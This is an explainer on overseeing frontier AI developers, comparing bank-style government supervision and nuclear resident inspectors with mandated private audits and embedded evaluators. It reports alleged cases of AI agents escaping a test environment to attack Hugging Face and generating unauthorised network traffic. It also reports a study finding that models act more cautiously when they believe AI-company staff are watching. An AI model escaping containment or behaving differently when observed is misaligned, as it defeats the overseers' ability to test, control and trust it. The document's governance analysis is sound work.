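# Government supervision and mandated private audits of frontier AI developers

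## Two ways to check an AI developer from outside

Government supervision and mandated private audits are two ways to check whether the companies that build the most powerful AI systems manage the dangers of those systems as they claim to. Under supervision, public officials examine the company themselves on an ongoing basis and have legal rights to information, as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors do. Under a mandated private audit, the law requires the company to have a review done by an outside firm, which the company usually chooses and pays. Both approaches are much older than AI, so most of the evidence on how they perform comes from other industries.

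The companies concerned are frontier developers, the small group that trains the most capable general-purpose models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten. The catastrophic dangers at issue are large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI agents that act against their developer's instructions and beyond its control.

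### What there is to check

A frontier developer typically writes its own safety framework, a policy that sets out which catastrophic risks the company tests for, which safeguards it applies and who decides on release. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model inside sealed computing environments, or sandboxes. In internal deployment, OpenAI's own employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, customers get access to it. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

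Nearly all of that is a claim about what people do. Somebody has to review the results, and a bad result has to be able to stop the model. Risk governance is the usual name for the people, procedures and decision rights a developer uses to find, judge and act on risks. A model tester gives one system a set of tasks and records what it does, while a reviewer of risk governance reads test logs, meeting minutes and access records, talks to staff, and tries to establish whether the company kept its own rules.

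In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework requires a test of cyber capability (how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software) before any internal deployment. A team has promised the company's engineers a new coding model by Monday, but the test takes more than a week. The team lead reasons that the model differs little from its predecessor, which passed, and gives staff access without the test. One engineer objects on the launch ticket that the framework makes no exception for small upgrades, and the lead closes the ticket. A month later, the company runs the test ahead of the public release, the model passes, and the company truthfully announces that it tested the model before releasing it.

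An outsider who tested the finished model would correctly find nothing wrong with it. But for a month the company's engineers gave an untested system access to their code, and a manager learned that skipping a required test has no consequences, though the next model may not pass it.

The best-known accident so far also began during internal use and testing. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and learned of the escape only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during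 testing. No court has tested these allegations. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports. If the allegation about internal policies holds up, the breach involved the same kind of failure as the skipped test, on a much larger scale. Either way, it happened at a stage that a check of released products would never reach.

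Model tests have their own problems, which make it more important to check the company's conduct. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. Models may also behave differently for different audiences. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed it was talking to. Answers tended to be more cautious when the model believed it was talking to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than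 it looks, and a checker has reason to ask how the company obtained it.

Model testing is still necessary, because a company that follows a poor framework exactly will pass a review that only compares paperwork with rules.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument that the law should attach to the developer. They call this entity-based regulation and set it against two alternatives, rules for particular uses of AI and rules for particular models. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; he has since moved to OpenAI.)

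Part of their argument concerns the trigger, the fact that brings a rule into effect. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending more computation when it is used. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. The count is also hard to define. Regulators would have to decide whether it includes failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data, and a developer could structure its training to stay under the threshold whatever they decided. A trigger based directly on dangerous properties would be worse in one respect, because it would reward developers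 for not looking for them.

The other part concerns what the rules cover, and it bears more directly on outside checks. Some risks do not come from any particular model. A developer may guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent both. Other risks depend only partly on the model. If a developer lets a powerful model trade on the financial markets for the company's own account, for example, the risk also depends on the other systems and staff around it.

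Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug already on sale rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next. American law accordingly regulates many banks largely as institutions and drugs largely one by one. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, since drug regulators also inspect factories. But a deployed AI system is more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it and the developer keeps changing it.

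Their sample rules would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on this kind of research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rules, but they answer that banking law already has tests for common control and that so few firms could qualify that the evasion would be obvious. A stronger objection is that if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, rules for the largest will miss them. They concede that they have no very good answer to that.

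They also decline to say how strict the rules should be. Their options range from compulsory disclosure to permanent inspection, as in the nuclear industry. In between are a chief risk officer who reports to the board and independent auditors for especially risky decisions. So the argument, if it succeeds, shows that someone should check the company, but not whether that should be an official or a hired firm.

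### Five questions about any checker

Any scheme for checking a developer from outside has to answer five questions. Who appoints the checker? Who pays? What may the checker see? What may the checker order? To whom does the checker answer? The pure forms of the two designs answer them like this:

| | Supervision | Mandated private audit, usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checker? | A public agency assigns its own examiners | The company chooses an outside firm, sometimes from an approved list |
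| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or regulated companies through a compulsory levy | The company, as the firm's client |
| What may the checker see? | Whatever the agency's legal powers reach; the examiner decides where to look | Whatever the law and the contract put in scope |
| What may the checker order? | Corrections, and in some systems a halt or a penalty | Nothing; the auditor reports and others act |
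| To whom does the checker answer? | The agency, and through it legislators and courts | The client, plus anyone the law entitles to the report |

An examiner who can choose where to look may request a list of every model staff have used since the last visit and compare it with the test records, which would reveal the missed test behind the engineer's closed ticket. A private auditor can do the same if the engagement covers internal deployment, but would miss the problem if it covers only released models. If both find it, the examiner can demand a correction, while the auditor writes a finding that may go first to the managers who allowed the test to be skipped.

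Real systems mix the answers. An agency can appoint a private firm and charge the company for its work. Fees from an industry can fund the public examiners who supervise it, as they do at the American agency that supervises national banks. A private auditor can owe its report to a regulator as well as to its client. The five answers are a better guide to how a scheme works than its label, which is often unreliable.

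### Where scrutiny stands in late 2026

Frontier developers so far face little government supervision or mandated private auditing. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other firms have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

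The broadest commitment to outside checks is voluntary. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so each company appoints its own checker. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January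 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing what such an arrangement looks like. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or evaluate AI models. They are an early version of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. The main dispute is now over how employee-like that access is. Depending on what each evaluation needs, assessors may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the researchers responsible, according to OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessing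 team and can choose which staff they talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

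Opinions differ on how much credit the pilot deserves. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed credible assessors doing valuable work that OpenAI was not forced to allow, but judged that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. ITPro thought political pressure had forced the company to act. The invented engineer would have trouble reaching these assessors, since the objection sits on an internal ticket and the engineer may not be on the approved list. The assessors also aren't looking for such objections. Transluce, for example, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. None of the four assignments that ITPro describes is to check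 whether OpenAI followed its own framework.

A few laws are beginning to bind AI developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how, under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and the European Union's AI Act places its own duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Reuters reports that some legislators in Washington want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

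Ordinary law already gives officials some access, though usually after harm has occurred. California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI about the July attack and later incidents. He alleges that the company responded with publicly available information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The dispute is now part of the case before the San Francisco Superior Court.

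## How a government supervisor examines a company

California needed a subpoena to question OpenAI about its runaway agents, but bank examiners seldom need one to question a bank. Congress has given the American banking agencies standing authority to examine banks and demand reports from them, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. Lawyers call these visitorial powers. Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, work from a public manual, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), so outsiders can see fairly exactly how they use that authority.

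### A year at a large bank

The OCC assigns a full-time examiner-in-charge, supported by teams of examiners, to each midsize and large bank. It periodically moves these lead examiners to other banks, partly to keep them objective. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the banks' parent companies, had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest in 2014.

By law, every bank must have a full examination every 12 or 18 months. At a large bank, the full examination consists of all the examiners' work over the year. The examiner-in-charge writes a strategy that gives each planned activity an objective, schedules it by quarter, and estimates the workdays and expertise it will take. A deputy comptroller approves the strategy. Examiners discuss it with the bank's managers, so the bank knows roughly what to expect, but the examiners can change the plan when new issues arise.

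Every quarter, generally within 55 days of its end, examiners review the bank's accounts and update their view of seven kinds of risk, including credit, liquidity and operational risk. For each, they record how much risk the bank is running, how well it manages that risk, and whether they expect the overall level to rise or fall over the next 12 months. Between these updates, they carry out target examinations, which cover one product, function or risk in much more depth. A target examination of credit card lending, for instance, might cover unpaid balances, fraud, processing errors, losses from low introductory interest rates and faulty disclosures.

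Examiners independently test the bank's key controls, in proportion to the risk, and in every cycle they must read some of the internal auditors' working papers. They don't normally review the outside auditor's papers unless the internal audit turns up serious problems or someone questions the outside audit. If doubts persist, they can check that the bank's assets and liabilities exist. In rare cases, with a senior official's approval, they confirm this with the bank's customers.

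At least once a year, examiners rate the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. They also give the bank a combined rating. The ratings go to the bank's board, and the law keeps them from the public. When examiners find a serious deficiency, they record it as a "matter requiring attention." The bank must respond with a plan that addresses the root cause, sets a realistic timetable and names the staff responsible. The examiners then check that the bank has carried out the plan.

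If that fails, the agencies can take progressively stronger measures. Since 2 November 2026, a joint rule of the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, has set what examiners must show before they can use some of these measures (Federal Register, 2026).

| Step | What the agency must show | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|---|
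| Supervisory observation | A weakness in policies, practices, condition or operations | Nothing compulsory |
| Matter requiring attention | An imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to, or a breach of banking law | The board must hear of it and the bank must correct it |
| Cease-and-desist order | An imprudent practice that has caused such harm or is likely to, or another ground such as a breach of law | The bank must stop, under a binding order |
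| Temporary order | A danger, such as insolvency, that cannot wait for the case to finish | The bank must stop at once |
| Civil penalty | For example, reckless conduct that causes more than a minimal loss | A fine for each day the conduct continues |
| End of deposit insurance | Unsafe or unsound practices, as judged by the FDIC's board | For most banks, the end of the business |

Intermediate measures in the OCC's 2023 enforcement manual, which it revised in August 2026, included limits on growth, business activities and dividends. The OCC warned that a bank that kept failing to fix its weaknesses might have to shrink, sell subsidiaries or leave some markets (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

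Supervisors rarely use the highest steps of the enforcement ladder. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a ratio of a thousand uses of the lower steps to one use of the highest, though this is more a figure of speech than a count. The lower steps work because bankers know that stronger ones can follow. The 2026 rule weakens that threat a little, because a bank's failure to correct a written finding no longer counts, by itself, as an unsafe practice that would justify an order.

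### Why examiners look at the process first

Banks make money by taking risks, so a risk is not necessarily a problem. Examiners check whether the bank has identified the risk, measured it, kept it within limits and told its board. They focus on this process partly because a team of twenty cannot check every loan, and partly because a bank with a weak process will keep making bad loans after examiners have dealt with the ones they found. It would also be hard to hold managers responsible for the bank's decisions if officials approved each one.

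The OCC expects banks with assets of $50 billion or more to write and follow a risk governance framework, and sets minimum standards for the board's oversight of it. AI developers do something similar with their safety frameworks, but a bank also has a government examiner who checks whether it follows its framework and can judge the framework itself inadequate.

The agencies have recently moved somewhat away from this approach. When it announced the new standards, the OCC (2026) told examiners to prioritize material financial risks and substantive breaches of law over concerns about policies, process and documentation. The rule's supporters had complained that bank staff spent more and more time on examiners' demands about non-financial matters. Opponents replied that bad procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, and that supervisors who must wait until harm is likely will often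 act too late. Some added that the standard would prevent action on improbable but severe dangers. The agencies answered that nobody had demonstrated the link between procedures and later losses, that it did not match their experience, and that the threshold for a written finding is lower than for an order. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

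The wording would suit AI badly, whatever its merits for banks. The accidents an AI supervisor would exist to prevent are improbable in any given month, and most skipped tests do no harm. An official who had to show that a skipped test was likely to cause a disaster could almost never issue an order. Making the framework legally binding would avoid this problem, because a breach of law is a separate ground for action and requires no forecast of harm.

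### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further than the bank agencies and has long posted at least two inspectors at every American site with an operating reactor. These resident inspectors have offices at the plant and can go almost anywhere in it without notice. An inspector typically starts the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and asking about any equipment that is out of service. The inspector may then sit in on the plant's morning meeting, walk through part of the site, watch a repair or a safety test, and read the problem reports workers have filed since the day before. Specialists from the commission's regional offices come in to inspect areas such as fire protection and radiation safety.

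The commission grades inspectors' findings by colour. For many reactor problems, the colour shows how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. Worse colours bring more inspections and more senior officials, and the commission can order a plant to shut. Resident inspectors share a canteen, and often a small town, with the people they inspect, so the commission has limited a posting at one site to seven years.

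Inspectors stationed on site can still miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid over several years, while resident inspectors were working there. Workers discovered the hole in 2002, when only a thin inner lining was still holding back the cooling water.

An AI developer has less to inspect in person, because most of the evidence is in logs, messages and test results that an examiner can read from anywhere. British bank supervisors, unlike those at the OCC, already work mostly from their own offices. The best reason to work on site is security. An examiner there can study a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on the company's machines, without taking away a copy that someone might steal.

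### Why access and discretion go together

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision by two powers, one to gather non-public information and the other to decide how to respond to it. The two are hard to separate because officials cannot request everything they are allowed to see, so someone has to choose where to look, which already requires discretion. Companies have little reason to answer fully if they know the supervisor will not act on the answers. Wills also expects developers that are open with their supervisor to earn lighter treatment, which is possible only if the supervisor has some say over that treatment.

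Rosenbacke and colleagues use the same reasoning against the voluntary schemes that developers adopted in the autumn of 2026. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay, and everyone knows in advance how a supervisor's question can lead to an order. In the most serious cases, the supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator working inside an AI company has none of these safeguards or powers, they argue, even with the right to publish.

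Wills lists several drawbacks of giving supervisors discretion. Officials may decide arbitrarily, or block useful products out of excess caution. Companies may not know what they have to do to comply. The supervisor's files also become a target for hackers.

### Does AI call for this?

Wills proposes that the legislature bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on developers' activities, safeguards and test results, and could request more information, read internal documents and sit in on meetings. At first they might mainly spread good practice from one developer to another. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision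 of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that supervision should be used only when no other kind of regulation can solve the problem and the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and he thinks frontier AI meets both conditions.

Banking and nuclear power are the industries best known for having government officials assigned to single companies. Advocates of doing the same for AI point to conditions that all three industries share, including complexity. A large bank is so hard to understand that an official who visits once a year will spend the visit catching up. The same seems true of AI developers, whose own staff do not fully understand what they build. But complexity also makes officials dependent on the company. Twenty officials cannot read everything that thousands of employees write, so they mostly read what the company has sorted and summarised for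 its managers or for them.

The argument from speed is stronger, although it also shows that AI examiners could not simply copy the banking timetable. Under the OCC's schedule, examiners might not review something that happened on the first day of a quarter until nearly five months later. A developer can train a model and start using it internally in less time. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Those engineers had full access, and an examiner might have done no better. But an examiner, with no launch date to meet, could have kept asking until somebody explained the traffic. The same paper proposes that a supervisor record how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. If checking took longer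 and longer relative to building, that would itself be a warning.

Advocates add that companies learn to satisfy a fixed rule while defeating its purpose, and that an official who can ask unexpected questions is harder to game. Financial companies have long gamed rules in this way. There is less of a record for AI, partly because there have been few rules to game, though Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that a threshold based on training computation invites gaming. The argument for discretion is decent, but people can also try to win over an examiner by being helpful and friendly and by supplying plausible explanations.

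Dedicated supervisory teams are expensive, so they are justified only when the stakes are high. The evidence is weakest on this point, and Wills describes many of the most serious AI risks as speculative. He argues that supervision lets a government watch those risks closely without yet restricting much, which is sensible as long as the supervisors show restraint.

Dedicated teams are also affordable only if there are few companies to supervise. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, eight bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision, and a similarly small number of frontier developers. The number of frontier developers may rise as capabilities spread. Dedicated teams also don't work for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can supervise everyone who runs a copy.

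The most difficult objection to supervision is that there are no settled measures of AI risk. Nuclear inspectors' colour ratings rest on an estimate of the risk of core damage, and a bank examiner can ask about capital or the loss the bank expects on a bad day. There is no agreed estimate of the chance that a frontier model will escape control or help someone build a weapon. Advocates reply that this is a reason to prefer supervision, because detailed rules need agreed measures even more than a supervisor's judgement does. That is true, but an examiner without such measures has a harder time persuading a company, a superior or a court. Even the bank agencies must show that a bank departed from "generally accepted standards of prudent operation", and AI developers have few such standards. An early AI supervisor could therefore be fairly confident in finding that a company had broken its own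 framework, but much less confident in finding that the framework was too weak. That would change only as examiners inspected several developers and could compare them.

### Knowing about a problem and not stopping it

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 although its examiners knew it had serious weaknesses. In its own review that April, the Federal Reserve counted 31 supervisory findings still open when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Federal Reserve staff had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, a mild enforcement step between a written finding and a formal order. The bank failed before they delivered it. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

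The Federal Reserve's reviewers concluded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems as it grew and, once they understood them, had not made it act quickly enough. The OCC and FDIC, neither of which was the bank's main federal supervisor, instead say in the Federal Register that the failures of 2023 show why examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. They also argue that their new standard would have allowed a timely finding, because a steep rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. They may be partly right, since a long list of findings can hide the important one, but that does not explain why a memorandum took seven months.

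The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, supervised Credit Suisse intensively but failed to prevent its collapse over a weekend in March 2023. In December 2023, FINMA reported that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it judged to be high or critical risk. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, it never used its strongest power. After the collapse, FINMA asked for more powers, including the right to impose fines and rules that would hold named senior managers accountable.

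A regulator that withdraws the licence of a bank that size may start the panic it wants to prevent, and the bank's managers know it. A supervisor whose only real power is to close a leading AI developer would hesitate for a similar reason, so AI supervisors probably need powers short of closure. Stopping a single act would be much easier. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short published list of things a supervisor could halt: the start of a training run above a certain size, the release of a model above a certain level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed environment. Each of these halts would delay a project without closing the company.

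### How examiners come to see things the company's way

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. In his 2009 report, based on interviews with staff, Beim described people who deferred to the banks, sought consensus before acting and were afraid to speak up. One interviewee claimed to have seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The report is valuable because supervisors rarely describe their own timidity to an outsider, but it relies on opinions from inside one institution and cannot show how much capture contributed to the crisis.

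Money can produce capture, most obviously when examiners hope for a job at the bank. But much of what Beim described can happen without that motive. An examiner spends all day with capable, well-paid people who know the business better, and gradually starts to find their explanations reasonable. Secrecy makes capture worse because almost nobody outside can see a finding the examiner decided not to write up.

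To guard against capture, agencies rotate examiners, and American law bars senior examiners from taking a job with a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the agency. Supervisors also compare several banks on one subject at the same time, which makes a lenient examiner easier to spot. Overlapping agencies can check each other, and some reformers would assign one member of each team to argue against the consensus. Concern about capture has persisted. Ten years after Beim, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, titled a report on large banks *OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture*.

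Rotation also has a drawback, since each new lead examiner has to learn a very complicated company from the beginning. In AI the drawback would be greater and the benefit smaller. There are so few developers that an examiner could move only a few times, and the same people change jobs among them. Wills regards capture as a particular danger where companies can pay far more than the government, which is largely the case in AI. Comparisons across companies look more promising. One team could ask every developer in the same month for a list of the models its staff were using and the test results for each. A company whose practices had slipped, or an examiner who had let that happen, would then stand out.

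### The skipped test, with an examiner at the company

Suppose the company in the invented case, where a team lead skipped a required cyber test, has a dedicated examiner. The examiner receives a monthly list of the models in internal use and can search the launch tickets. The examiner sees a model with no test result and asks the team lead how it got approval. The lead sincerely explains that it is a small upgrade of a model that passed. The examiner asks to see the rule that exempts small upgrades and learns that no such rule exists.

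By this time the model may have been in use for several weeks, so the examiner has not prevented the breach. With a quarterly review, the model would probably have passed its late test and gone on sale before the examiner asked about it. With a live feed of internal launches, the examiner might ask on the afternoon of the launch. The engineer who objected could also call the examiner directly, without waiting for anyone to notice the closed ticket.

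The consequences of the missing test depend on the law. If the framework is only the company's own policy, and the examiner works under something like the 2026 banking rule, the missing test is at most an observation, and the company doesn't have to act on it. If the law obliges developers to follow their frameworks, skipping the test is a violation. The examiner can then demand a plan that names a responsible manager, sets a deadline and fixes the cause, which is that a team lead under pressure could waive a safety test alone. If the company skips a test again, the supervisor could order it to release no model to its staff until someone outside the product team has signed off on the test result.

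All of this assumes the examiner is still willing to challenge the team lead. An examiner who has spent four years at the company and watched dozens of small upgrades pass their tests may agree with the team lead and leave the ticket closed.

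## How a mandated private audit is carried out

An auditor's job is narrower than a bank examiner's. The company makes a statement about itself, and the auditor reports whether the evidence supports it. The most developed system of this kind is the yearly audit of companies listed on American exchanges, and proposals for auditing AI developers borrow heavily from it.

### The audit of a listed company

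Federal securities law requires a listed company to publish annual financial statements and have an independent accounting firm audit them. A committee of the company's outside directors chooses the firm, agrees on the fee and signs an engagement letter, a contract that sets out the work. Because the company pays the firm, the firm has a reason to please it.

The auditor measures the accounts against generally accepted accounting principles, which both sides know in advance. These principles determine, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. In most larger companies, the auditor must also assess the internal controls, which are routines meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that two people approve every large payment.

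Nobody can check every transaction, so the audit team first decides how big an error would have to be to matter to investors and which accounts could contain one, then spends most of its time on those accounts. To test the rule that two people must approve each payment, an auditor might follow one payment from the first request to the bank transfer, then select 25 payments from several thousand and check each for both approvals. Some tests don't rely on the company's own records. For example, auditors write to its bank to confirm a balance, or watch staff count the stock in a warehouse.

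At the end the firm signs an opinion. A clean opinion means the firm judges that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular problem, an adverse opinion rejects the accounts as a whole, and a firm that could not get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. The company files the opinion with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, which makes it public.

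The auditor can't make the company change anything. But the SEC generally refuses accounts that carry a qualified or adverse opinion, and an exchange can eventually delist a company that fails to file acceptable accounts. Managers therefore tend to correct the figures before the auditor signs. An adverse opinion on internal controls has a milder effect, because the SEC accepts it and leaves investors and lenders to react.

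### What the signature is worth

In accounting, a full audit gives reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly questioning managers and comparing figures, and the accountant reports only that nothing came up to suggest the statement under review is wrong.

Banks that sell a company's new shares often want limited assurance from an auditor about the weeks since the company's last accounts. Current American rules let an auditor give this assurance only within 135 days of the end of the last period it audited or reviewed, according to Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026). In November the rule-makers proposed replacing the fixed limit with the company's next filing deadline, so a past audit or review would still support the assurance for only a limited time.

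An auditor attests to a specific claim about a specific period so that evidence could disprove it. "Our models are safe" is too vague, but an auditor can check "Between January and December we ran the cyber test before every internal launch." The risk of lawsuits is another reason to keep claims specific. In public comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, one commenter wanted AI audits kept as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA expected that audits might have to weigh several factors until people agreed on standards, which made it critical for auditors to disclose their scope and methods.

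Auditors who give a clean opinion do not promise that there is no fraud, though investors often think they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes auditors' record at detecting deliberate fraud as weak.

### Who inspects the auditors

After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect audit firms, under the SEC's supervision. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years, and it publishes a report on each inspection.

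PCAOB inspectors reviewed 64 of KPMG's audits in 2025. They chose 48 mainly because of risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four to look at current topics, such as audit work done in offshore centres (PCAOB, *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP*, 2026). The inspectors read only parts of each file, generally the more complex or risky parts. They had no direct access to the clients' managers or books, so they relied on KPMG's audit papers and what the clients had published. The board must keep any criticism of a firm's quality control secret unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months.

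The most serious class of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, generally means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence, though the opinion may still have been right. Inspectors found eight deficient audits at KPMG and classified none of them as having an incorrect opinion.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such deficiencies at the six largest firms:

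| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Firms outside the global accounting networks did worse. Eight that the board inspects every year had a combined deficiency rate of 52% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), compared with 39% for all inspected firms, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*.

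Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate how often ordinary audits are deficient. The difference between the two groups isn't always large, though. At KPMG in 2023, 11 of the 43 audits chosen for risk were deficient, as were 4 of the 15 chosen in other ways. In 2025, none of the 16 KPMG audits chosen in other ways was deficient. These samples are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with a real improvement.

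*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's blog, is more sceptical. It puts the odds that chance explains EY's fall from 28% to 5% at 1 in 6,000, so either the audits or the inspections changed. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The article suggests that inspections may have softened under a board almost all of whose members the SEC has replaced. Firms can confidentially challenge draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final ones, but the article acknowledges that it is speculating about whether they did so. Other evidence is mixed. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board's staff saw improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. But according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection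 problems*, a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions found more inspected audits with problems since 2022.

The figures may soon be harder to interpret. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the board's chair plans for inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on firms' own quality-control systems.

### Auditing a frontier developer

Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers, but Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of how such an audit might be carried out. They propose that outside experts use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if audits become more common.

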